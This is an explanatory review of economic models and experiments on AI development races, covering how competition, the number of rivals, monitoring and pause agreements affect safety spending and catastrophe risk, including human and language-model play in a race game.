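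Decisiveness may also rise as a race goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what to build, and they spent far more. If AI follows this path, openness about capabilities would help early but could become dangerous near the end, when developers know what works and only need to do it first. Managers would behave the same way if they merely believed the end was near.

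Telling rivals how capable an AI model is differs from telling them how to build it. In Gan's model, if every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to the pace they would choose if they decided together. In practice, developers publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When a close race is the safer one

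Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, challenge the idea that a close race is always more dangerous. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, partly by chance. In each period, a state can use the technology, wait until it understands the technology better, or use a less powerful version that it already understands well.

In one example, a state that uses the most powerful version it can build runs an 11 per cent risk of disaster at each attempt. A state with one more step of knowledge can build something just as powerful with a 1 per cent risk. A state that is behind but still has a chance may therefore gamble on a technology it only half understands. If it catches up, it can compete with the safer version, and the overall risk falls. The leader may also move early to end the race before the other side causes a disaster.

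This happens only if enmity is high and the laggard's cruder technology has a decent chance of working. Otherwise the laggard waits, and the risk rises when it catches up and has technology worth using. An AI developer a few months behind could be in either situation, depending on how much it fears losing and how well its present methods could work.

The two models differ on closeness mainly because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In the 2013 model, the follower cuts safety even further than the leader, but this does no damage because the follower never wins. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, either side can cause the disaster. In both models, and in that of Emery-Xu and colleagues, more enmity never makes a race safer and often makes it more dangerous. This is the most robust result in the theory, and it makes the doubts about the size of the prize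 matter a great deal.

### Danger from the losers

A developer that loses the race can still affect overall safety, because it may test a dangerous model before the winner finishes or build its own powerful AI afterwards. In the earlier example, the leader chose a safety level of 0.8 and the follower chose 0.4. If both levels counted equally, overall safety would be 0.6 even before either developer changed its behaviour.

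Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states invest less in safety when part of the danger comes from their rivals, because each bears the full loss of speed from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. Pollution works in much the same way. When states don't know their capabilities, enmity is 0.9 and both sides count equally, each state's safety is 45 per cent lower under the formula, provided that it was already below the maximum. For AI, the version of the model in which rivals add to the danger is more realistic than the original, since several developers already run powerful models at the same time.

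### When safety costs little

In the 2013 model, a team that chooses complete safety loses one point from its score. This loss is a safety tax, meaning the performance, money or time that a developer gives up to make a system safe. If the tax is *t* points instead of one, the same reasoning as before gives the leader a safety level of lead ÷ (*t* × *e*). With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, halving the tax from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety level from 0.2 to 0.4, and a tax of 0.2 allows complete safety.

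Some safety work may help a developer compete, because business customers want reliable software that does what they ask. A developer would do that work however strong the competition. Safety and competition conflict over precautions that customers do not notice or will not pay for, such as months of testing for a danger that has never occurred.

When research makes safety easier to achieve, developers may take more risk and lose part of the benefit. In Stafford and colleagues' example with an enmity of 0.3, both states avoid the most powerful version when its risk is above about 20 per cent. Once the risk drops below about 17 per cent, both use it at every stage, and the total chance of disaster jumps. Further safety improvements lower that chance again.

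Gan finds a milder effect. In that model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept the same pace. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. In the 2013 model, making safety easier to achieve can only help, because teams cannot move on to a more dangerous product. Real developers can, so they seem likely to offset some of the gain. There is less reason to expect them to cancel all of it, which in Stafford and colleagues' model happens only near certain thresholds.

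### When second place still pays

Many models still have a single winner. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for example, one developer takes everything, and safety testing slows a developer down. Gan replaces this with a contest in which arriving early only improves a developer's chances of winning the commercial prize. A developer one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with a one-in-three chance if all three are level. Every developer that survives also keeps a business worth something.

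Developers in this model choose how much of their compute to put into capability research, while the share for safety stays fixed at 5 per cent. Racing leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. The chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two developers racing, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. With three, it falls to 49 per cent if arriving early matters half as much for the prize, and to 12 per cent if timing does not matter at all.

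Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the importance of arriving early so that developers would race at the assumed speed, which means these percentages are not forecasts. The comparison between the cases is more useful, and suggests that the quick changes of leader in 2026 should reduce the pressure on safety, as long as developers expect the lead to keep changing quickly once AI is powerful.

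### More than one decision

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and earn nothing until the race ends. Real developers sell products during the race, and they can lose those sales if their carelessness is discovered. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds in which developers share a market in proportion to their speed. In each round, a developer that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing for that round.

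Suppose that cutting safety doubles a developer's speed. Against one careful rival, it then takes two thirds of the market instead of half. On market income alone, cutting safety is worthwhile only if the chance of being found out is below 25 per cent. Audits and whistleblowers could raise the chance above that, but a large enough prize at the end of the race could still make cutting safety worthwhile.

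A developer that makes a series of decisions can also change course after a frightening test result, or slow down for as long as its rival does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes this furthest, with two firms that can change their speed at any moment.

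## When rivals would hold back: models of a race over time

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. They find that this depends mainly on how dangerous the race is. If the danger is high enough, each firm does best by holding back for as long as the other does. In a middle range of danger, the same two firms could end up either holding back or racing.

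### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In the model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. Safety is a threshold that rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1, so a racing firm's capability grows faster than the threshold. The frontier is the leading firm's capability. While the frontier is at or below the threshold, no catastrophe can occur. Once the frontier is above it, both firms face the same hazard, meaning the rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not occurred yet. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

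A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. When both race, each firm's profit therefore grows at α − β. Firms discount future profit at a rate *r*. Pacing here means that both firms keep exactly to the threshold, which avoids all danger but slows the growth of profits. Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ. For two firms that start level at the threshold, the expected value of future profits, in multiples of current yearly profit, is:

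value of pacing = 1 ÷ (*r* − *g* × (α − β))

value of racing = 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ)

With a discount rate of 0.10, net profit growth of 0.04 and a safety speed of 0.5, pacing is worth 12.5. Racing is worth 14.3 if the hazard is 0.01 a year, but only 9.1 if it is 0.05. The two are equal at a hazard of 0.02, where the extra growth from racing offsets the danger.

These firms are not very cautious. Both would race just below the switch point, even though a hazard of 0.02 a year adds up to an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe within ten years. They count only their own lost profits. Firms that also cared about harm to others would slow down sooner.

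Even when pacing is better for both firms, each still decides on its own. The table shows what can last as an equilibrium if α is 0.12 and β is 0.08, which keeps net growth at 0.04.

| Hazard | In the example | What can last |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | Below 0.02 | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | 0.02 to 0.06 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × α | Above 0.06 | Pacing only |

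Pacing can last if and only if it is better for both firms than racing. Each firm expects the other to start racing if it breaks away, so breaking away gets it no more than the value of racing. At a hazard of 0.05, it would give up pacing, worth 12.5, for racing, worth 9.1.

Racing can last at that hazard too. If a firm slows down alone from a level start, it loses business without making anyone safer, because the faster firm sets the frontier. A firm with a lead can avoid the danger until its rival catches up by slowing to the threshold's speed, but it gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*) × α, or 0.06 a year. It will do this against a rival that never slows only if the hazard is above 0.06. The temptation to get ahead therefore doesn't change the hazard at which pacing becomes possible, but racing remains possible at much higher hazards.

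The middle range is wide when rivals take a lot of business from each other. As β shrinks towards zero with net growth still at 0.04, the two cutoffs meet at 0.02, and the firms can no longer end up in a race that both regret. Some real developers talk as if they were in the middle range. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused.

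Faster safety research helps firms hold back, because they lose less growth by waiting for it. Raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs in the example to 0.008 and 0.024. But if the hazard rises steadily with the distance between the frontier and the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety research comes to full speed.

A pause can also come too late, because models already above the threshold stay dangerous while the firms wait for safety to catch up. At a hazard of 0.05, two level firms expect to do better by pausing than by racing only if the wait is shorter than about 5.9 years. Pacing also requires a large concession from a firm with a lead, which has to let its rival draw level before the two can advance together.

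### Hidden models, slow news and trust

So far, we have assumed that each firm sees its rival's progress at once. In another version of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each firm keeps its model hidden for a fixed time before release. A firm that stops holding back can then race without its rival knowing. When the rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm keeps the lead it has built.

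In the example, pacing at a hazard of exactly 0.02 can hold only if there is no delay. At 0.025 it can hold with a delay of up to about 19 months, and at 0.03 with a delay of up to 3.4 years. The longest tolerable delay also depends heavily on the value of a lead. If α is 0.24 and β is 0.20, it drops from 3.4 years to 1.2 years at a hazard of 0.03.

Those delays seem long because the example assumes slow growth. If every rate were ten times higher, the 3.4 years would become about four months, and leading AI companies have been growing much faster than 12 per cent a year. In the model, a hidden system also earns nothing and endangers nobody until its release. But developers use unreleased systems in their own research, so secrecy is probably more profitable and more harmful than in the model. One remedy in the paper is for an outside evaluator, such as METR, to work inside the company and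 report on its internal progress.

*Racing to Ruin* models a race in which a firm that stops developing AI can never restart. Development creates the danger, which disappears when both firms stop. If each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends no later than the point where another step would add more danger than profit, even if the rival stood still. When firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, Fudenberg and Koh find equilibria in which catastrophe is certain. Neither firm ever stops, because the first to do so would fall behind for too long before its rival followed.

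Distrust can have the same effect. Suppose each firm would prefer to stop at once if its rival did, but suspects that the rival may be the kind that never stops. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in catastrophe. With moderate trust, the firms may stop immediately or race forever, and with high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help. At moderate trust, a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the news instead of stopping first, and if both firms wait, neither stops. Early stopping becomes possible again only when detection is faster still.

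### Why developers race faster than they would choose together

These models show whether firms would hold back, but not how many months of safety work would be lost to a race. Gan estimates this by modeling three developers competing for a commercial prize. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

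Extra time helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up month by month. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 per cent. But delay also adds danger, because a powerful model is dangerous for every month it is in use. Training a stronger one adds a separate danger, since nobody yet knows its properties. Three quarters of the total danger falls in the second half of the climb in capability, which racing developers cover in about three months.

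If the three developers race, they put half of their compute into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for all three, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8 per cent. The rule maximises the developers' joint payoff, which excludes what customers lose by waiting and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else.

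The common rule cuts capability research from 50 per cent of compute to 0.06 per cent. This makes the takeoff period only about four times as long, because compute doubles every six months whatever the developers do. By month 69 they have roughly 2,900 times as much as at the start. Investors seem unlikely to pay for so many chips while developers do almost no capability research. A rule that could delay the finish by at most 12 months would do much less, leaving a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

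Racing developers go faster than the common rule for two reasons. First, finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning the prize at its rivals' expense. Second, a catastrophe would destroy all three businesses, but each developer counts only the loss of its own. Gan calls this the hazard externality, using the economists' term for a cost that falls on somebody else.

For a racing developer, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, made up of 0.25 per cent from getting the money sooner and 2.5 per cent from better odds of winning the prize. Because the developer counts only a third of the damage, it keeps speeding up until each month saved adds three times that gain, or about 0.083, to the cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the whole period). Under the common rule, everyone finishes together and nobody's odds improve, so the developers accept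 another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard by as little as 0.0025.

The table shows the effect of removing one cause at a time. Its figures come from applying Gan's formulas to two scenarios, one where racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe and one where it carries a 25 per cent chance.

| | Months, 75% scenario | Chance of catastrophe | Months, 25% scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
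|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 18 | 75% | 18 | 25% |
| Each counts all the hazard it adds, but the contest remains | 37 | 33% | 37 | 8% |
| No contest, but each counts only its own loss | 55 | 12% | 33 | 10% |
| Common rule | 69 | 6% | 48 | 4% |

In the 75 per cent scenario, removing the contest closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. That figure overstates the contest's role, because the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other, and removing either one slows the race a lot. If developers first had to count all the hazard they add, the contest would account for only 39 per cent of the gap. The two figures average 65 per cent. In the 25 per cent scenario the average is 44 per cent, so the hazard externality becomes the larger cause. A policy that only reduced the prize would therefore close most of the gap if AI is very dangerous, but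 less of it if the danger is moderate.

### More developers, or one that holds back

When another developer joins, each one bears a smaller share of the damage it risks and has one more rival for the prize, both of which make it race harder. This assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of developers. If each newcomer adds its own full hazard instead, Gan finds that each developer may slow down once there are more than three, but the total danger still rises with every addition up to five, the largest number tested.

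In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result from different assumptions. In their model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources between speed and safety, and more of the pool goes to speed as the number of firms grows. Above a critical number, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Gan's model, by contrast, each new firm brings its own compute. A start-up that rents chips another developer would have used fits the fixed-pool model better, while one that rents newly built capacity is closer to Gan's.

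The two studies also differ over what one careful developer can achieve. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model the response is weaker. If one of the three developers cuts its research share to the common rule's 0.06 per cent, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

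A smaller cut may even make rivals speed up. With *n* developers, rivals slow down in response to a small cut only if the prize is worth more than *n* × (*n* − 2) times the business that each developer keeps anyway. That is more than three times with three developers, and more than eight times with four. In Gan's main scenario, which has three developers, the prize is worth exactly three times that business, so a small cut by one developer doesn't change its rivals' speed. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to the common rule would not hold either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

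### Sharing findings and auditing safety

In Gan's model, full sharing of findings slows the race as much as the common rule does, because it removes both causes. It ends the contest, since research by any developer moves all of them forward together, and it also removes the hazard externality. A developer that contributes a third of the shared research brings about a third of the progress and a third of the danger. It therefore weighs the two in the same proportion as the industry would, and has no reason to go faster than the industry would choose.

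The result holds only if developers publish all their findings immediately. A developer that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which restores part of the contest. Keeping research private has the same effect. Releasing a finished model for anyone to download would not be enough, because developers would also have to share the findings that help build the next one.

Safety audits do not remove developers' reasons for speed. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary commitments of September 2026 that cover safety controls and audits but not speed. If audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the racing developers would put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4.1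 per cent. The model cannot show how well the audits would work. They might catch a dangerous AI system before release, which would reduce the danger without any change in speed.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes a rule that would also limit speed. Developers would have to spend at least 25 per cent of their compute on safety research and 70 per cent on serving customers, which leaves 5 per cent for capability research. In Gan's model, limiting every developer to 5 per cent lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40 per cent, even if safety research gets no more compute than before.

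### How much depends on the starting numbers

Gan's model takes the 75 per cent, the 18 months and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's scenario. The group gave these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of making AI safe. Gan took the lower figure of 25 per cent from a group of forecasters who estimated the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 per cent.

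For some inputs, no strength of contest can make developers choose the assumed research share of 50 per cent. This happens when:

- the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months;
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent;
- a 12-month pause for safety research would still leave a chance of catastrophe above about 49 per cent;
- more than about 79 per cent of the danger comes from having powerful models in use, and the rest from training stronger ones.

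Developers still race when the model's calibration fails. With a takeoff period of 9 or 12 months and the contest at its usual strength, they put 95 per cent of compute into capability research, the most the model allows. When the chance of catastrophe is below 12 per cent, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push them past the assumed speed. At the risk levels that the median researcher gives, then, the model still predicts a race but does not support blaming it on the prize.

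The most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule. Gan's model assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 per cent figure for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes the figure also applies to a pause.

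### Why a long pause gets harder to keep

A common rule would have to last for years, while compute kept growing. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it secretly resumed work, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader, which has now paused. By month 24, its compute would have grown enough to cut this to less than six months, leaving the leader less time to discover the breach and respond.

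Shorter warning requires closer monitoring, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the follower could catch up in under 6.9 months, and monitoring then costs more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this 19-month limit to almost 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If each country also carries out safety research that the other can verify, the limit rises from 19 months to more than 25, because the pause is then worth more to both.

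The dates depend on assumed costs and benefits, but the mechanism does not depend on exact figures. It also works against evenly matched rivals. A follower with as much compute as the leader could close the same six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12. Leading AI companies have similar amounts of compute, so a pause between them might give even less warning.

### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

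In the models so far, enough danger gives rivals a reason to hold back. David Tan, a finance researcher, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Suppose that deploying powerful AI costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of going safely. If it goes safely, the first developer to deploy gets the AI's full value. If it fails, each developer loses 100. If the AI is worth 60, the developer that deploys first expects to lose 30 (half of 60, minus half of 100, minus 10). The developer that lets its rival go first expects to lose 50, so both rush to deploy despite the expected loss.

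The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both developers, so it cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Leading is better whenever the AI is worth more than 20, whether the loss from a catastrophe is 100 or 1,000. A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival hurries even more as the catastrophe gets worse, because it believes going first protects everyone.

The cancellation occurs only because a developer that waits expects its rival to deploy anyway, at the same risk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, both developers can wait, and a greater danger makes waiting more attractive. Tan's model describes developers who no longer expect that both will wait, and low trust has the same effect in *Racing to Ruin*.

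Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that danger can also make firms too slow to release a product. In their model, each of two firms can release an AI product now and gain a larger share of the market, or test it first, when it may also learn from the other's experience. As the chance that the product is unsafe rises, the firms stop releasing too early, and each hopes the other will go first. When the chance is higher still, neither releases early. A rush is more likely if their technologies are similar, because a firm whose product is safe can expect its rival's to be safe too and fears losing the market to it. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and that the harm then stops. This assumption fits a faulty chatbot better than an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

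## How people and AI models behave in experimental races

The players in these models work out which choice benefits them most and make it, but real people might copy a rival, panic when they fall behind or ignore the odds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid people to play a simple AI race and recorded their choices.

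### A race for two pounds

Each participant played a company in an online race against an anonymous partner. In every round, the two simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Choosing Unsafe also earned more immediately. Against a Safe rival, choosing Unsafe earned 2.4 units and choosing Safe earned 1, while against an Unsafe rival the amounts were 2 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

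The danger came after the last round. The winner, or both players in a tie, ran a risk of losing everything they had earned in the race:

risk = maximum risk × share of rounds played Unsafe

Only the winner risked losing everything, and the maximum chance of this was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 per cent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 per cent chance of losing everything.

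The table shows what a player can expect to earn, in units, from a race of average length if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Player's choice and rival's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At 60 and 90 per cent, the players do much better if both stay Safe, but a player whose rival is Unsafe earns more by being Unsafe too. Fudenberg and Koh's firms face the same problem when the danger is in the middle range.

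Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that people would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and that their taste for risk would affect how often they chose it. Both predictions failed. People chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at either level, although the higher risk cuts the expected earnings of two Unsafe players from 27 units to 7. Participants had picked one of six gambles before the race as a measure of their taste for risk, and their pick did not predict how they played.

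The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing these results. It chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time, significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and willingness to take risks. In this group, 69 per cent of participants came from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group, so the extra eight points may partly reflect who took part.

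### Following a rival and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked at how choices changed during a race, using 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. When a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would turn an even chance into about 65 per cent.

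The paper takes its title from the effect of falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. The p-value is 0.048, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least this strong about 5 per cent of the time. It rises to 0.113 if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice. In a simpler version of the analysis, the pattern reverses, and players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The effect is hard to measure partly because Unsafe moves put a player in front, so the leaders include many people who were choosing Unsafe anyway.

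Researchers who search their data after an experiment, instead of registering one test in advance, can run many tests, and some will succeed by luck. If they run 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. A common correction is to multiply each p-value by the number of tests. The p-value for following a rival is 0.002, so it would stay below 0.05 after a correction for 20 tests, but the p-value for falling behind would not stay below 0.05 after a correction for two.

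The finding that players follow a rival is also more plausible because people often copy the other player's last move in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard laboratory game about cooperation. But the estimated effect is less than half as large, with a p-value of 0.057, in the preregistered regression, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. Some of the apparent copying may just reflect differences between reckless and careful pairs. An experiment that matched people with a computer choosing its moves at random could separate copying from those differences.

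### From players to companies

Everyone in this experiment competed with a rival for the same prize. No group played alone, so the results cannot show that competition makes people choose less safely. The unsafe option paid more in every round, and someone playing alone might have chosen it just as often.

A reckless winner also risked only their own money, and a player could avoid that risk by staying behind. An AI catastrophe would harm the losers too. The experiment therefore leaves out Gan's hazard externality, the harm to rivals that a developer ignores, and cannot show whether shared danger would have made these players more or less careful.

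Participants could earn at most £5 on top of a £2 fee. A manager who could lose a company, or who thinks the technology could kill people, has far more reason to stop and think, but also has far more to gain. The experiment had no board that could veto an Unsafe move, no court that could punish it and no customers who could leave because of it. Boards, courts and customers should make cutting safety harder for a company than for a participant, although investors may push the other way.

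One difference between the game and real competition directly affects the best result. After each round, players saw whether their rival had been Safe or Unsafe. Companies see when a competitor releases a model but rarely know which tests it skipped, so they can only copy the cuts they discover or suspect. How companies have behaved under pressure is better evidence than any game.

### Language models in the same race

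In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself. Most were cheap, small models, not their developers' best. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for five of the models. The figures for people leave out the first round.

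| Player | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |

The other two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe in 22 and 33 per cent of the first five rounds, respectively. Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. Its average of 33 per cent suggests that it also mostly chose Safe when the maximum risk was 60 per cent. In the table of earnings, that pattern is the most profitable for two copies of the same model, and people's choices were far from it.

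People varied more than most of the models. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns of play in the first five rounds, and these patterns covered 87 per cent of the players' records. People showed all eleven. Three of them accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's play, and two accounted for all of Opus 5's. Both of Opus 5's patterns began with a Safe move by each side. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's play fitted none of the patterns.

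An AI model can also match people's average while playing differently. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, compared with 56 per cent for people. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each Unsafe choice from five facts about the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. For Sonnet 5 it was 51 per cent, so that model seemed to follow its rival much as people did.

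The instructions had a stronger effect than anything that happened in the race. When the researchers changed the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very fond of risk, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The results are therefore poor evidence of how managers would behave. They matter more if a company lets AI agents make such decisions, because whoever writes the instructions would largely determine how safe the agents are.

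In theory, more rivals usually make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five players, using only the two OpenAI models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 per cent. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But this is a weak test of the theory, because the payments in each round also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

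These larger races weakly support the idea that falling behind leads to risk-taking. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading or tied for the lead. For GPT-5.4-nano, the gap was only three percentage points. When the instructions described a risk-loving executive, GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time in the lead and 50 per cent in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that its earlier Unsafe moves had put it in the lead, a problem that also arises in the human data.

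It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Stronger models probably do better. A model that can't follow the race may be reacting only to the words "safe" and "unsafe".

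### Role-play by experts

Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, gives players far more freedom. Four teams usually play the governments of the United States and China and a technology company from each country. Each turn, a team divides its research effort among projects and takes up to two actions of its own invention, such as signing a treaty, poaching staff or spying, which it can keep secret. A facilitator decides what happens. If a team builds the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe. A full session takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

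*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four were for groups from AI companies, and others were for think tanks, insurers, students and people training to work in the field. In at least ten games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance.

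A race between the companies almost always developed when all research was public. Companies close to developing the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until the end, or tried to get governments to pay for it. Several teams often developed it on the same final turn. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and they commonly broke these agreements, sometimes by continuing their research in secret.

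Falling behind had a different effect in these games than in the laboratory. In quite a few of them, the team in second place attacked the leader, often by hacking, to stop it from finishing. The laboratory game didn't allow such attacks, and a company on its own would be less likely to attempt one than a company with a government behind it.

These games support fears about runaway competition less strongly than Axios reported. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the game so that companies "will race ahead" unless governments act early, which means that when companies race, the players are partly following the rules. The three facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and relied heavily on memory for the rest, so "common" and "often" in their account are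 impressions rather than counts.

Another problem is that most players came from circles already interested in AI risk, and people who expect a race may act one out. All five conference games took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is widespread. Players also know that the game will be over by the evening, so a team that breaks a treaty on the last turn never has to deal with the consequences. Even AI experts can behave differently when they have nothing to lose. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners have missed, such as the attack from second place, than for estimating how often real companies would neglect safety.

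## What cheaper compute does to safety in theory

The players in these experimental races chose between safe and unsafe moves but did not have to buy anything. Real developers pay for compute, and its price affects how much they buy and how they use it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) includes that price in a model of a race. In the model, cheaper compute can make developers safer or less safe, depending on how much harder safety becomes as AI becomes more capable.

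### Buying performance and safety

Each developer in the model buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance and safety, which it produces as follows:

performance = *B* × (performance compute)^β

safety = *A* × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponent β is the percentage by which performance rises when performance compute rises by 1 per cent, and α is the equivalent for safety. If either exponent is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double the result in that kind of work.

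The remaining exponent, θ, is the safety tax exponent, the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent and safety compute stays the same. If θ is zero, a powerful system is no harder to make safe than a weak one, and if it is 1, doubling performance halves safety. The exponent could be negative if only safe systems performed well. Self-driving cars might be like this, because few people would buy one unless it was both capable and safe.

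These formulas express safety as the odds against a developer causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 means odds of nine to one against, or a 90 per cent chance of not causing one. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. The winner gets a prize if nobody causes a disaster. If anyone does, every developer suffers the same loss. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, while in the other version only the winner can.

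### A lower price for everyone

Suppose that a price cut leads identical developers to buy *c* times as much compute for both purposes. The extra safety compute multiplies safety by *c*^α. But performance rises by a factor of *c*^β, which divides safety by *c*^(θβ). Overall:

new safety = old safety × *c*^(α − θβ)

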